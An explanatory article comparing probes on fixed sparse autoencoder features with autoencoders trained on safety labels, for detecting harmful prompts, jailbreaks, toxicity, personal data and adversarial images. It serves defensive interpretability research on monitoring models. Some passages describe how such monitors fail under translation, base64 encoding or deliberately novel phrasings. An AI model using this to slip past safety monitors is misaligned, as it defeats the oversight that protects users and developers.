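# Probing fixed sparse autoencoder features or training the autoencoder on safety labels

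## What autoencoders and probes are, and where labels can enter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one. It rewrites that state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and researchers can often name what each non-zero number tracks, such as a language, a topic or a tone of voice. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that takes the internal state as input and outputs a score for one property, such as whether the user's request is harmful. Both tools belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They interest AI safety researchers because a model's internal state may contain signs of problems that don't appear in its text.

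A researcher with prompts labelled harmful or harmless can use the labels in three ways. They can fit a probe on the features of an already trained SAE, train the SAE itself with the labels so that some of its features come to match them, or fit the probe on the model's raw internal state and keep the SAE for other work. Researchers disagree about which to prefer, and much of the disagreement depends on how probes and SAEs work.

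### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token. That vector is the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe the main run of these vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its own output:

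h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each token separately. An activation halfway through the model is therefore a running total of what the earlier layers have contributed.

Reading such a vector one coordinate at a time mostly fails, because a single coordinate can respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own coordinate. This is possible because a space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly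 perpendicular.

Representing more concepts than there are dimensions causes false readings. For example, if three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, an activation of length 1 along one direction reads as 1 on that direction and −0.5 on each of the other two, though neither of those concepts is present. With thousands of dimensions, the false readings can be far smaller, and they stay manageable as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

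Barez and colleagues present this as two hypotheses. The first is that directions are a good unit for concepts, and the second is that there are more of these directions than dimensions. SAEs depend on both being roughly right. However, neurons with several unrelated meanings can also arise in networks that have dimensions to spare, and researchers have found representations that no single direction captures.

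### The autoencoder

A concept, in the definition that *Position* (2025) uses, is a quality that an input may or may not have. An SAE is a way of looking for the directions that go with concepts when nobody has supplied a list of them. Write x for an activation. The SAE has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z, called the code, is much longer than x. Shu and colleagues cite SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B whose codes have about 32,000 and 128,000 entries, 8 and 32 times the length of the activation. The decoder multiplies each entry of the code by a fixed direction in activation space (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results. An entry together with its direction is called a feature. Barez and colleagues use that word more broadly, for any structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept,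 but work on SAEs normally uses the narrow sense.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The squared-error term penalizes errors in copying the activation. The other term is the sum of the sizes of the entries in the code, weighted by λ. Without this second term, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of entries and copy it well without separating its features.

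The aim is to have few nonzero entries, but training penalises the sizes of the entries because a plain count is flat almost everywhere. Changing an entry from 2.0 to 1.9, for example, leaves the count the same, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. However, the size penalty can be reduced without making the entries any sparser, since halving every entry and doubling every decoder column gives the same x̂ at half the penalty. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.

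The penalty has another side effect, which that repair does not remove. Suppose one feature is present with true strength a. The SAE minimises (a − z)² + λz by setting z = a − λ/2, which is always a little too low. This underestimate is called shrinkage, and it is one reason for two popular alternatives. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of each code and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes any entry below it and passes larger ones through unchanged.

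Training an SAE requires a lot of text but no labels. According to Shu and colleagues, Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, took 4 billion tokens to train an SAE with 16,400 features and 16 billion to train one with a million. Afterwards, a person or another language model names each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and summarizing what they share. Researchers hope each feature will be what *Position* calls interpretable, meaning that its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. The loss rewards sparse codes and accurate reconstructions but does not directly reward interpretability.

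### How good is the copy?

The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, x − x̂, is the reconstruction residual. The plainest score is its average squared length, but that number is hard to compare across layers, since some layers have much larger activations than others. Dividing by the spread of the activations around their mean x̄ solves this:

fraction of variance unexplained = ||x − x̂||² / ||x − x̄||²

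with both parts summed over many tokens. An SAE that output the mean every time would score 1, and a perfect one 0. Variance explained is one minus this fraction, so if the activations have an average squared distance of 50 from their mean and the residual averages 10, the SAE explains 80 per cent of the variance. Some researchers train on the ratio itself: *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) presents it as the usual main term in the loss of a TopK SAE.

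A more demanding test replaces x with x̂ at one layer of the language model, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The drop in performance can be large even for a good SAE. Shu and colleagues report a finding by Gao and co-workers at OpenAI that reconstruction errors can reduce performance about as much as cutting the model's pretraining compute to a tenth. Squared error weights every direction in the residual equally, but the later layers may depend heavily on a component that was small to begin with. All of these scores are averages over general text, so a property that appears in one prompt in ten thousand barely affects them.

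### Probes

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression finds w and b from labelled examples by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe puts more probability on the wrong answer. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. Fitted straight on activations like this, it is a raw-activation probe.

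A probe that scores well shows that the activation contains the information in a linearly separable form. It doesn't show that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues emphasize this limitation and also warn that the probe may have learned something merely correlated with the label. One standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original score reflects the probe's flexibility more than it reflects the model.

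Most of this literature reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

### A probe on features, worked through

The same classifier can take the SAE's code as its input in place of the activation, and that makes it a feature probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give a clear recipe, which they applied to 113 yes-or-no datasets. They ran each labelled prompt through a language model (mainly Gemma 2 9B), took the activation at the last token, where everything earlier in the prompt can have left its mark, and passed it through the encoder of an existing SAE. Then for each feature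 i they computed

d_i = |mean of z_i over positive prompts − mean of z_i over negative prompts|

and kept the k features with the largest d_i. On those k they fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. The result is a k-sparse probe. They used k = 16 for probes that a person could read through and k = 128 for better performance, out of SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features.

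Here is the recipe on an invented case, with four prompts and three features that somebody has already named.

| Prompt | Label | Locks and doors | Acting against someone's will | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door | harmful | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Write a note that tricks a friend into sending me her password | harmful | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3. Explain how to change the lock on my front door | harmless | 5 | 0 | 0 |
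| 4. Write a note thanking a friend for her help | harmless | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over harmful prompts | | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean over harmless prompts | | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Difference d | | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The locks feature has the largest values in the table but ranks last because it is about as active on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Used alone as a score for harm, it would have an AUROC of 0.375, since it ranks one of the four harmful–harmless pairs correctly and two wrongly, and ties on the fourth. With k = 1, the probe keeps only the "acting against someone's will" feature. Suppose the regression fits a weight of 2 and an offset of −2. Prompt 1 then gets σ(2 × 2 − 2) = σ(2), a probability of about 0.88, prompt 2 gets 0.98, and the two harmless prompts get 0.12 each. Both harmful prompts score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUROC is 1.

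The ranking goes by raw size, so a feature with the value 0.1 on both harmful prompts and zero on the others would come last even though it would separate the classes perfectly.

Let k = 2, which adds the friendship feature. This feature is more active on the harmless prompts here, so the regression gives it a negative weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for unwilling victim and −1 for friendship, and the offset is −1. The probe still classifies all four prompts correctly. Now suppose there is a fifth prompt: "Write a warm thank-you note to a friend that gets her to open an infected file." If the unwilling-victim feature is 1.5 and friendship is 4, the two-feature probe gives σ(3 − 4 − 1), or 0.12, and misclassifies the prompt as harmless, while the one-feature probe gives 0.73.

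The problem was distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for it by fitting probes on ordinary datasets and then changing the test prompts, for instance by translating them into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. In safety work the shift is often deliberate, since people who want to get past a monitor look for phrasings that its makers didn't think of. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that larger values of k gave better probes on average with ordinary test data, so keeping fewer features is not a general solution.

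### Where the labels go in

In the recipe above, we finish training the SAE before using any labels. We then use the labels to choose which k features to keep and to fit k weights and one offset. The gradient of the classification loss, which gives the direction to adjust each weight during training, is applied only to those k + 1 numbers. We call the autoencoder fixed because its encoder and decoder don't change after they are trained for reconstruction.

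Labels can also enter earlier and less visibly, through the choice of training data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains SAEs with 16,384 features on about 206,000 activations per model, all from safe data, for use in methods that flag unsafe inputs as anomalies. The loss is the usual reconstruction plus sparsity, with no gradient from labels. But someone had to decide which data were safe, and that decision affects every weight in the SAE because the reconstruction gradient comes only from the accepted examples. Shu and colleagues describe a milder version, the Specialized SAE, which uses text from one subject area, found by searching a large corpus, so that the subject's rarer concepts get enough examples.

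The direct route is to write the labels into the loss:

L = L_rec + λ_sp L_sparse + λ_sup L_cls

L_rec and L_sparse are the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, and L_cls is a classification loss computed from the code. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of this form, plus a term that smooths the decoder directions. Its L_cls is the cross-entropy of a linear probe that takes the whole code as input and trains alongside the SAE. Setting λ_sup to zero gives an ordinary SAE. As λ_sup grows, reconstruction matters less and the code becomes more like the hidden layer of a classifier.

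It is worth following the label gradient through this loss, because it doesn't go everywhere. For a prompt with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), predicted probability p and probe weight w_i on feature i, the calculus gives

∂L_cls/∂z_i = (p − y) w_i

For prompt 1 in the table and the one-feature probe, this gradient is (0.88 − 1) × 2, or about −0.24. Training moves against the gradient, so it shifts the encoder weights to make the feature more active on this prompt. A feature at zero gets no gradient, because ReLU is flat there. The labels train the probe and the encoder directly, but L_cls gives the decoder no gradient because it doesn't contain W_dec. The labels affect the decoder directions, which anybody steering the model would add or remove, only through the encoder. They alter the codes, and the reconstruction term then trains the decoder to rebuild activations from those codes.

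*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) introduces labels in stages to predict when a model that matches images to text will misclassify an image. It trains an SAE without failure labels, freezes it while a small network on top learns the labels, and then trains both together. In the joint stage, only the 300 most active of 49,152 features pass the label gradient back on any image. Leaving out the joint stage reduced accuracy more than leaving out the frozen stage.

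*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one feature for each labelled concept and applies a classification loss to the reserved features without a probe, so the gradient directly reaches the encoder weights for those features. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) instead uses the concepts to fix the structure of the code in advance, and training can be confined to the decoder. The labels then act through the code that the decoder takes as input.

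These routes overlap a little in practice. Yeon and colleagues describe their smoothing term as free of safety labels. Its formula uses none, but they compute the term from safety-labelled prompts balanced across kinds of harm, so labels still enter through the data. The safety-minded designs all keep the language model's own weights fixed while the SAE trains, so the labels change how the SAE describes the activations but not the activations themselves.

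These choices lead to three positions. Supporters of the fixed autoencoder train it only for reconstruction and sparsity, and use the labels only to train a probe on its features. Supporters of the label-trained autoencoder include the labels in its loss so that a few reserved features, or the whole code, align with the property they want to detect or control. A third group trains its detectors on the raw activations and uses the SAE to explain what a detector has learned and to find things nobody had thought to label.

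## The case for a fixed autoencoder with probes on its features

Training an SAE takes far more compute than fitting a probe on its features, so the case for a fixed autoencoder starts with reusing one SAE for many tasks. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained an SAE with 512,000 features on activations from GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of chat. They used this SAE for four tasks: detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Each task needed a logistic regression and at most about ten thousand labelled examples, and none of the tasks influenced the SAE.

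Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* makes the same point about guardrails, the filters that companies run on traffic to and from a model. If a company wants a fine-tuned classifier to detect something new, it must retrain the classifier and check that it still performs as well on the old tasks, or run a second classifier alongside it. A new probe leaves the existing probes unchanged and takes almost no extra compute to run. Most of this argument applies to probes in general, since probes on raw activations can share activations too. But only an SAE lets people reuse the work of interpreting its features. Once somebody has established that a feature tracks, say, the airborne spread of pathogens, that knowledge applies to every later probe that uses the feature.

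Keeping labels out of the SAE also makes a match between a feature and a label more informative. In the invented example of the four prompts, the feature for acting against someone's will separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Reconstruction training produced that feature without any labels for harm, so the match is evidence about the activations and the prompts. If the labels had helped shape the feature, the match would partly be a product of the training. Mistakes in the labels also do less damage, because a mislabelled prompt can spoil one probe's weights without changing the features that other probes use.

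### Weights that people can read

In a linear feature probe, each product w_i z_i is the amount one feature adds to the probe's score for a prompt. For the thank-you note with the infected file, the unwilling-victim feature contributed +3 and the friendship feature −4. From these numbers, a reader can tell why the probe called the prompt harmless and which weight to distrust. A raw-activation probe computes the same kind of sum, but each coordinate of the activation mixes several concepts, so its terms explain little by themselves. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives this reason for studying the weights of attack detectors through SAE features. The study found a problem with the detectors, as 28 to 44 per cent of the top features depended on which datasets were in the training mix.

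In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team built detectors for harmful prompts about biological weapons. One of them, a decision tree with only three features, is the most readable classifier in this literature. The features respond to dangerous pathogens, to turning something into an aerosol and to keeping a pathogen viable. The thresholds were all close to zero, so the tree amounts to a few yes-or-no questions about what the prompt mentions. Decision trees did worse than logistic regression in their tests, though trees on features did better than trees on raw activations.

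### Why features might overfit less

A probe overfits when it learns patterns that hold only in its training examples. A raw-activation probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. With 200 labelled prompts, it can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, because a linear classifier in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points in general position under any labelling. A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. A feature probe with k = 16 fits only 16 weights and a bias. If its features track real concepts, it should generalize to new prompts better than a direction that happened to separate the training prompts.

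But the figure of 17 leaves out the choice of features. There are about 2²²⁸ ways to pick 16 features from 131,072, which is more than the 2²⁰⁰ ways to label 200 prompts. Ranking features by the difference in their means uses very little of that freedom, but with so many candidates, some will differ between the classes by chance. The argument therefore depends more on the features being meaningful than on there being few of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found it less persuasive after running their own tests, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for feature probes across 113 datasets.

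SAE features may help more when there are no unsafe examples to learn from. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports that CVDD, an existing anomaly detector, improved from a mean AUROC of 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters when it used SAE features instead of activations. Such a detector has no labels to identify the useful directions, so it plausibly gains more from features that already separate them.

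### Reading the whole prompt

An SAE produces one code per token, but a verdict on a prompt needs a single vector. The recipe in the previous section used the last token. Bricken and colleagues also tried taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt:

m_i = max over tokens t of z_{i,t}

If the aerosol feature has the values 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 over five tokens, the last token gives 0, the mean gives 1.2 and the maximum gives 6. Taking each feature's maximum over the tokens is called max-pooling. The result shows which features were active anywhere in the prompt and how strongly, but not where. It contains roughly 100 times as many active features as the last token's code.

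Max-pooling makes much less sense on raw activations. Suppose activations have two entries, and two concepts have the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A prompt mentions the first concept at one token and the second at a later one. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (1, 1), which scores zero along both directions, so both concepts are lost. With an SAE that has a feature for each concept, both features would have a maximum of 1. Tillman and Mossing found the same contrast in GPT-4o, where max-pooling substantially improved feature probes and made raw-activation probes worse.

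The Anthropic team trained probes on synthetic prompts, using the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, the second through an SAE with a million features. With max-pooling, feature probes did about as well as raw-activation probes or slightly better on synthetic test prompts. But on the test set the team calls "human", last-token probes beat max-pooled ones in the small model, and raw activations did slightly better than features in Sonnet. The team suspects that the max-pooled probe, with so many more features available, had overfitted to the synthetic prompts, a problem that features were supposed to solve.

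The comparison also favoured the SAE in two ways. The team had trained it on extra biology text, which improved results on every test set except "human". Their raw-activation probe also used only simple pooling rules, though they note that learned pooling might help both kinds of probe. So the test shows that feature probes can compete with an ordinary raw-activation probe on a subject covered heavily in the SAE's training data. The team presented this as an informal result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and still recommended raw activations where performance matters most.

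Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE without task-specific text, which makes their result more informative. Probes on max-pooled SAE features generally beat a probe on the last token's raw activations, except on film reviews with few labels. The signal in those reviews seems to collect at the last token, so the other tokens mostly added noise, and using only the last token's features worked better.

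The last-token probe may not have been the strongest baseline for raw activations. The researchers also tried max-pooling the activations and averaging them after rescaling each to length one, and both did worse. They didn't try learned attention pooling, a stronger baseline that removed much of the gain from pooled features in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. They did test prompted probing, which adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and fits the raw-activation probe at the end of the question. This needed fewer labels than the feature probe and did about as well when labels were plentiful, but it requires running the model on extra tokens. They recommend SAE probes when there isn't enough compute for those tokens at the time of use but there is enough to train an SAE beforehand. The study supports choosing SAE probes over last-token probes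 in that situation, but leaves open whether a raw-activation probe with better pooling would do as well with less computation.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, pooled by adding up each feature's values over the prompt. They then recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, which they call binarisation. They took public Gemma Scope SAEs for three versions of Gemma 2 and fitted logistic regressions on the whole binary code, for tasks that included spotting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), unsafe instructions and toxic text in several languages. They scored the results by F1:

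F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature probes had macro F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat both a word-count baseline and a raw-activation probe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the classes. Precision is the share of items flagged as a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of items in the class that the classifier flagged.

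That raw-activation probe read only the last token, while the feature probe read every token, so the comparison can't separate any benefit of the SAE from the benefit of reading the whole prompt. Even so, the difference was sometimes tiny. For toxicity in the original languages, the feature probe scored 0.794 at the best layer of the 9B base model, and the raw-activation probe scored 0.792. Across two models and three layers, the feature probe was ahead three times and behind three times, never by more than 0.014. In another comparison, which varied the amount of training data, the feature probe scored 0.85 to 0.90 and the raw-activation probe 0.80 to 0.85.

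Pooling may explain only part of the disagreement between Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the two studies also differ in how they select features, in their classifiers and in their baselines, and recommends a matched test that holds the model, layer, data and tuning budget fixed. Gallifant and colleagues still show that a classifier given only which features were active, without their strengths, can perform about as well as one given the last raw activation.

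There is also evidence that SAE features can be reused across models. Features from the 2B model were nearly as good as the 9B chat model's own features, and sometimes better, at predicting whether the 9B model would answer a factual question correctly. SAEs trained on text also gave usable features for classifying pictures when applied to a related vision-language model.

### When the data change

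People who build a monitor rarely have labels from the traffic it will be used on, so resistance to overfitting would be most valuable on that traffic. Bricken and colleagues translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. On the translated set, feature probes had an AUROC of 0.96 and raw-activation probes 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated version. The SAE used for the 0.96 result was trained on a mix that was 90 per cent biology. They also give the example of a student's question about recovering from pneumonia. Rewriting the question in text-message spelling changed the raw-activation probe's classification, but the feature probe still classified it as harmless.

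Tillman and Mossing got a less encouraging result without such a mix. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test between chat conversations and single messages. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the feature probes did worse than last-token raw-activation probes on unfamiliar data in two of four cases, and the problem was the change of language.

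Gallifant and colleagues also found that a toxicity probe trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian or German had an F1 score 15 to 20 per cent lower than that of a probe trained in the target language. The 20 most useful features for English overlapped little with those for Spanish or Chinese, at around 0.06 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. If features stood for concepts regardless of language, one would expect much more overlap.

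The strongest result for feature probes comes from a product. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter personal information out of messages to its AI agents. It couldn't use real customers' details for training, so Goodfire trained detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Goodfire has a commercial interest in SAEs doing well, because it sells an interpretability platform called Ember and advertises this project in *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

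The detector runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model. Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama's layer 12 activations using English and Japanese text, froze it, and fitted a classifier that marks each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so it lacks the single weight per feature that makes a linear probe easy to read. On real messages, it had higher recall than probes on raw activations. It did as well as a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, when a detection had to match the item's exact boundaries, but did worse when covering half the item was enough.

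This study gave raw activations the fairest test of the five. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on them and kept the boosted trees, which performed best. It also tuned attention probes extensively, but their performance too dropped more than the SAE probe's on real traffic. The task was to label single tokens, so a difference in pooling over the prompt can't explain the result. The use of boosted trees still leaves some doubt, because a tree splits on one coordinate at a time, which suits features better than the mixed coordinates of an activation. A linear probe on raw activations may have lost less performance in the shift to real traffic, even if it started lower.

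The result surprised Goodfire, which suggests that the unusually large shift, the small SAE, the token-level task or the Japanese text might explain it. Raw activations did better than SAE features on English alone, when the test data resembled the training data. The result is good evidence for using feature probes on a multilingual, token-level task with synthetic training data, and weaker evidence for using them to classify whole prompts. In Goodfire's most quoted comparison, the probe had an F1 of 96 per cent, while the same Llama model had 51 per cent when simply prompted to do the task. That compares probing with prompting, so it doesn't show whether the probe needs an SAE.

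A test on images has a larger gap and a weaker baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has altered slightly so that a vision-language model describes something that isn't there. The researchers trained SAEs inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ordinary images, for reconstruction only. They then gave every feature a score on each image:

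score_i = (highest value of feature i) × log(1 + number of image tokens where it is active)

SAEgis averaged this over 100 attacked images and over 800 clean ones, and kept the 256 features whose average on the attacked images most exceeded their average on the clean ones. To judge a new image, it counts how many of the 256 are active per image token. It flags the image if the count exceeds a threshold, set so that 2 per cent of a separate set of clean images would also be flagged. The detector adds no trained weights, so it is even simpler than a feature probe.

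The raw-activation baseline averaged the activations of clean images and of attacked images, then classified each new image by which average its activations were closer to in angle. With three layers combined, the baseline had a mean F1 of 98.0 on familiar kinds of image, and SAEgis had 97.3. When the researchers chose features on one dataset and tested on another, for example from medical scans to everyday photographs, SAEgis scored 94.4 and the baseline fell to 82.2. Both methods' scores changed little when the attack method changed instead.

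When the images changed, the baseline's recall hardly moved, but its precision fell sharply. In one of the worst cases it had a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 51.2 per cent, which on a test set of 100 attacked and 100 clean images means false alarms on about 95 of the clean ones. That can happen when all the scores drift past a fixed threshold, even if attacked images still score higher than clean ones. AUROC would show whether they did, but the SAEgis experiments measured only precision, recall and F1. The experiments show that counts of active features drift less than angles between activations do, which matters when a threshold has to be fixed in advance. They don't show that a good probe on raw activations would fail, because they didn't include a trained linear probe.

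Fomin tested this directly on text prompts with a trained probe. Using Llama 3.1 8B and a collection of attacks and harmless prompts, Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and got an AUROC of 0.912 from raw activations and 0.838 from features. The two probes used different layers, 31 and 27, but raw activations did about equally well at both. Fomin matched Gallifant and colleagues' scores on jailbreaks only when training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

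### Choices that change the result

Because the SAE is fixed, researchers must either make most of the following choices before seeing any labels or accept those made by the developers of a public SAE.

| Study | Where it reads the model | Features in the SAE | Pooling over tokens | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Middle layer | 1 million (Sonnet) | Maximum or last token | Whole code, with a penalty that favours few |
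| Gallifant and colleagues | Early, middle and late layers | 16,000 to 131,000 | Sum, then 0 or 1 | Whole code |
| Tillman and Mossing | Three quarters of the way through | 512,000 | Maximum | 1,000 |
| Goodfire | Layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | None, one verdict per token | Whole code |
| SAEgis | Two early vision layers and the link to the language model | 32,768 | Average count | 256 per layer |

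**Layer.** Middle to late layers usually work best for properties of meaning. Gallifant and colleagues got their best scores from the middle of three layers. An early layer can work better for attacks on pixels. When SAEgis was tested on an unfamiliar attack on one image set, features from the first vision layer detected 91 per cent of the attacked images, compared with 35 per cent for features from the link to the language model. A raw-activation probe can use any layer, but a feature probe needs one with an SAE. Fomin settled for layer 27 because it was the deepest with a public SAE.

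The width of an SAE is its number of features. Wider SAEs can represent rarer concepts but also tend to split a broad concept into several narrow ones. A few hundred training examples may then activate only some of the narrow features, so the probe gives the others no weight. Goodfire suspects that its narrow SAE, with only 8 features per dimension of the activation, helped for this reason. Gallifant and colleagues also found that wider SAEs did worse when the probe used all the features, though they note that Kantamneni and colleagues saw the opposite after selecting features by difference in means.

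**Sparsity.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that the average number of active features per token, known as L0, has a correct value. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions always appear together, each with strength 1, and the SAE may use only one feature. A feature for the first concept alone leaves a squared error of 1, while a feature pointing halfway between the two leaves no error, so training produces the blend. Too high an L0 also produces mixed features. They found that probes that use only a few features perform best at about the L0 their method recommends, and that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

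*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true concepts are known. Raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision, and no setting achieved both high recall and high precision. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels on raw activations. Tuning the sparsity helps, but it didn't close this gap in the test.

**Pooling.** Taking a feature's maximum activation across tokens suits a property that may appear in only one sentence of a long prompt, but the maximum becomes noisier with length. A feature that fires by mistake on one token in a thousand has about an 86 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 2,000 tokens, if the mistakes are independent. The mean dilutes brief signals, so a correct activation of 6 on only one of those tokens averages out to 0.003. *AbsTopK* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the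 maximum on 35 tasks with inputs cut to 128 tokens. Researchers have not settled on a default, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) still compares the mean, the maximum, the last token and a softmax-weighted sum.

Bricken and colleagues found that if the language model learned to use markers for the human's and the assistant's turns, the text for training the SAE and the text for training the probe both need the same markers. Adding them to the probe's data improved their feature probes.

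Tillman and Mossing found that keeping 1,000 features worked roughly best, although 10 were competitive for harassment when labels were plentiful. SAEgis needed at least 128 for stable recall. These numbers weaken the argument that such probes are readable. A person can check 10 features and their weights in an afternoon, but hardly anyone will check 1,000. A probe that size is readable mainly because someone can look up the few features behind a particular verdict.

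## The case for reserving features for labelled concepts

A probe on a fixed autoencoder may need hundreds of features for one property, because reconstruction training does not reward an SAE for representing that property with a single feature. The sparsity penalty can even favour splitting it up. Suppose toxic text comes in two kinds, insults and threats. Both add a shared direction t to the activation. Insults also add a direction a, and threats add a direction b. The three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE could reconstruct an insult exactly from a toxicity feature and an insult feature, each with the value 1, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature along t + a with the value √2 would also reconstruct it exactly, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours one feature for insults and another for threats, with no feature for toxicity as a whole.

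Real concepts each have many more than two kinds, so a single concept can be spread across many features. A feature can also mix concepts. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, one feature blends two concepts because they always appear together.

Some researchers conclude that anyone who wants a toxicity feature should train the autoencoder to have one. Before training, they reserve one feature for each labelled concept and add a loss that makes it follow the labels. The remaining, unlabelled features reconstruct the rest of the activation. Nobody then has to search the features for the concept, and the reserved feature's decoder column provides a direction for steering. The label loss acts directly on only the few reserved features, whereas other designs use labels to shape every feature at once.

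### SCAR

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tried the simplest version, with one reserved feature out of 24,576. Their SAE copies the output of one MLP in Llama 3 8B. Writing h₀ for the reserved feature's value before the activation function, the loss is

L = ||x − x̂||² / ||x||² + CE(σ(h₀), y)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activation, which keeps it on a scale similar to the other term. CE is the cross-entropy with the label y. The loss has no sparsity penalty because this is a TopK SAE, though its k of 2,048 is large for an activation with 4,096 dimensions.

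Every token gets the label of its whole prompt, so the word "the" counts as toxic in a toxic prompt and as harmless in a harmless one. Härle and colleagues expect such words to average out over training. The loss uses h₀ before ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the labels can train the reserved feature even when it is inactive.

SCAR was trained separately on toxic text, unsafe prompts and Shakespeare's style, and compared with the same SAE trained without labels. A decision tree fitted on the unlabelled SAE's code was used to find its best feature. Trees fitted on SCAR's code needed up to 98 per cent fewer nodes than those on the unlabelled SAE's code to reach an F1 of 0.9. SCAR's toxicity feature also rose with toxicity on a second dataset not used in training.

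To steer the model, they replaced the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction and multiplied the reserved feature by a factor between −100 and 100. A factor of −100 reduced the toxicity of Llama's continuations by about 15 per cent on average, and by up to 30 per cent after very toxic prompts. Llama's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Multiplying the unlabelled SAE's best feature by the same factors made the model repeat single characters, which the toxicity classifier scored as harmless.

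That contrast probably exaggerates the value of the labels. The same factor can be a much larger change for one feature than for another, depending on each feature's normal size. In the group's later work, steering with an unlabelled SAE by adding a decoder column to the activation caused no such collapse.

### G-SAE and a score for isolation

The later method is G-SAE, short for guided SAE. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one feature for each of several concepts and average the label loss over them:

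L = ||x − x̂||² / ||x||² + average over concepts i of CE(f_i, y_i)

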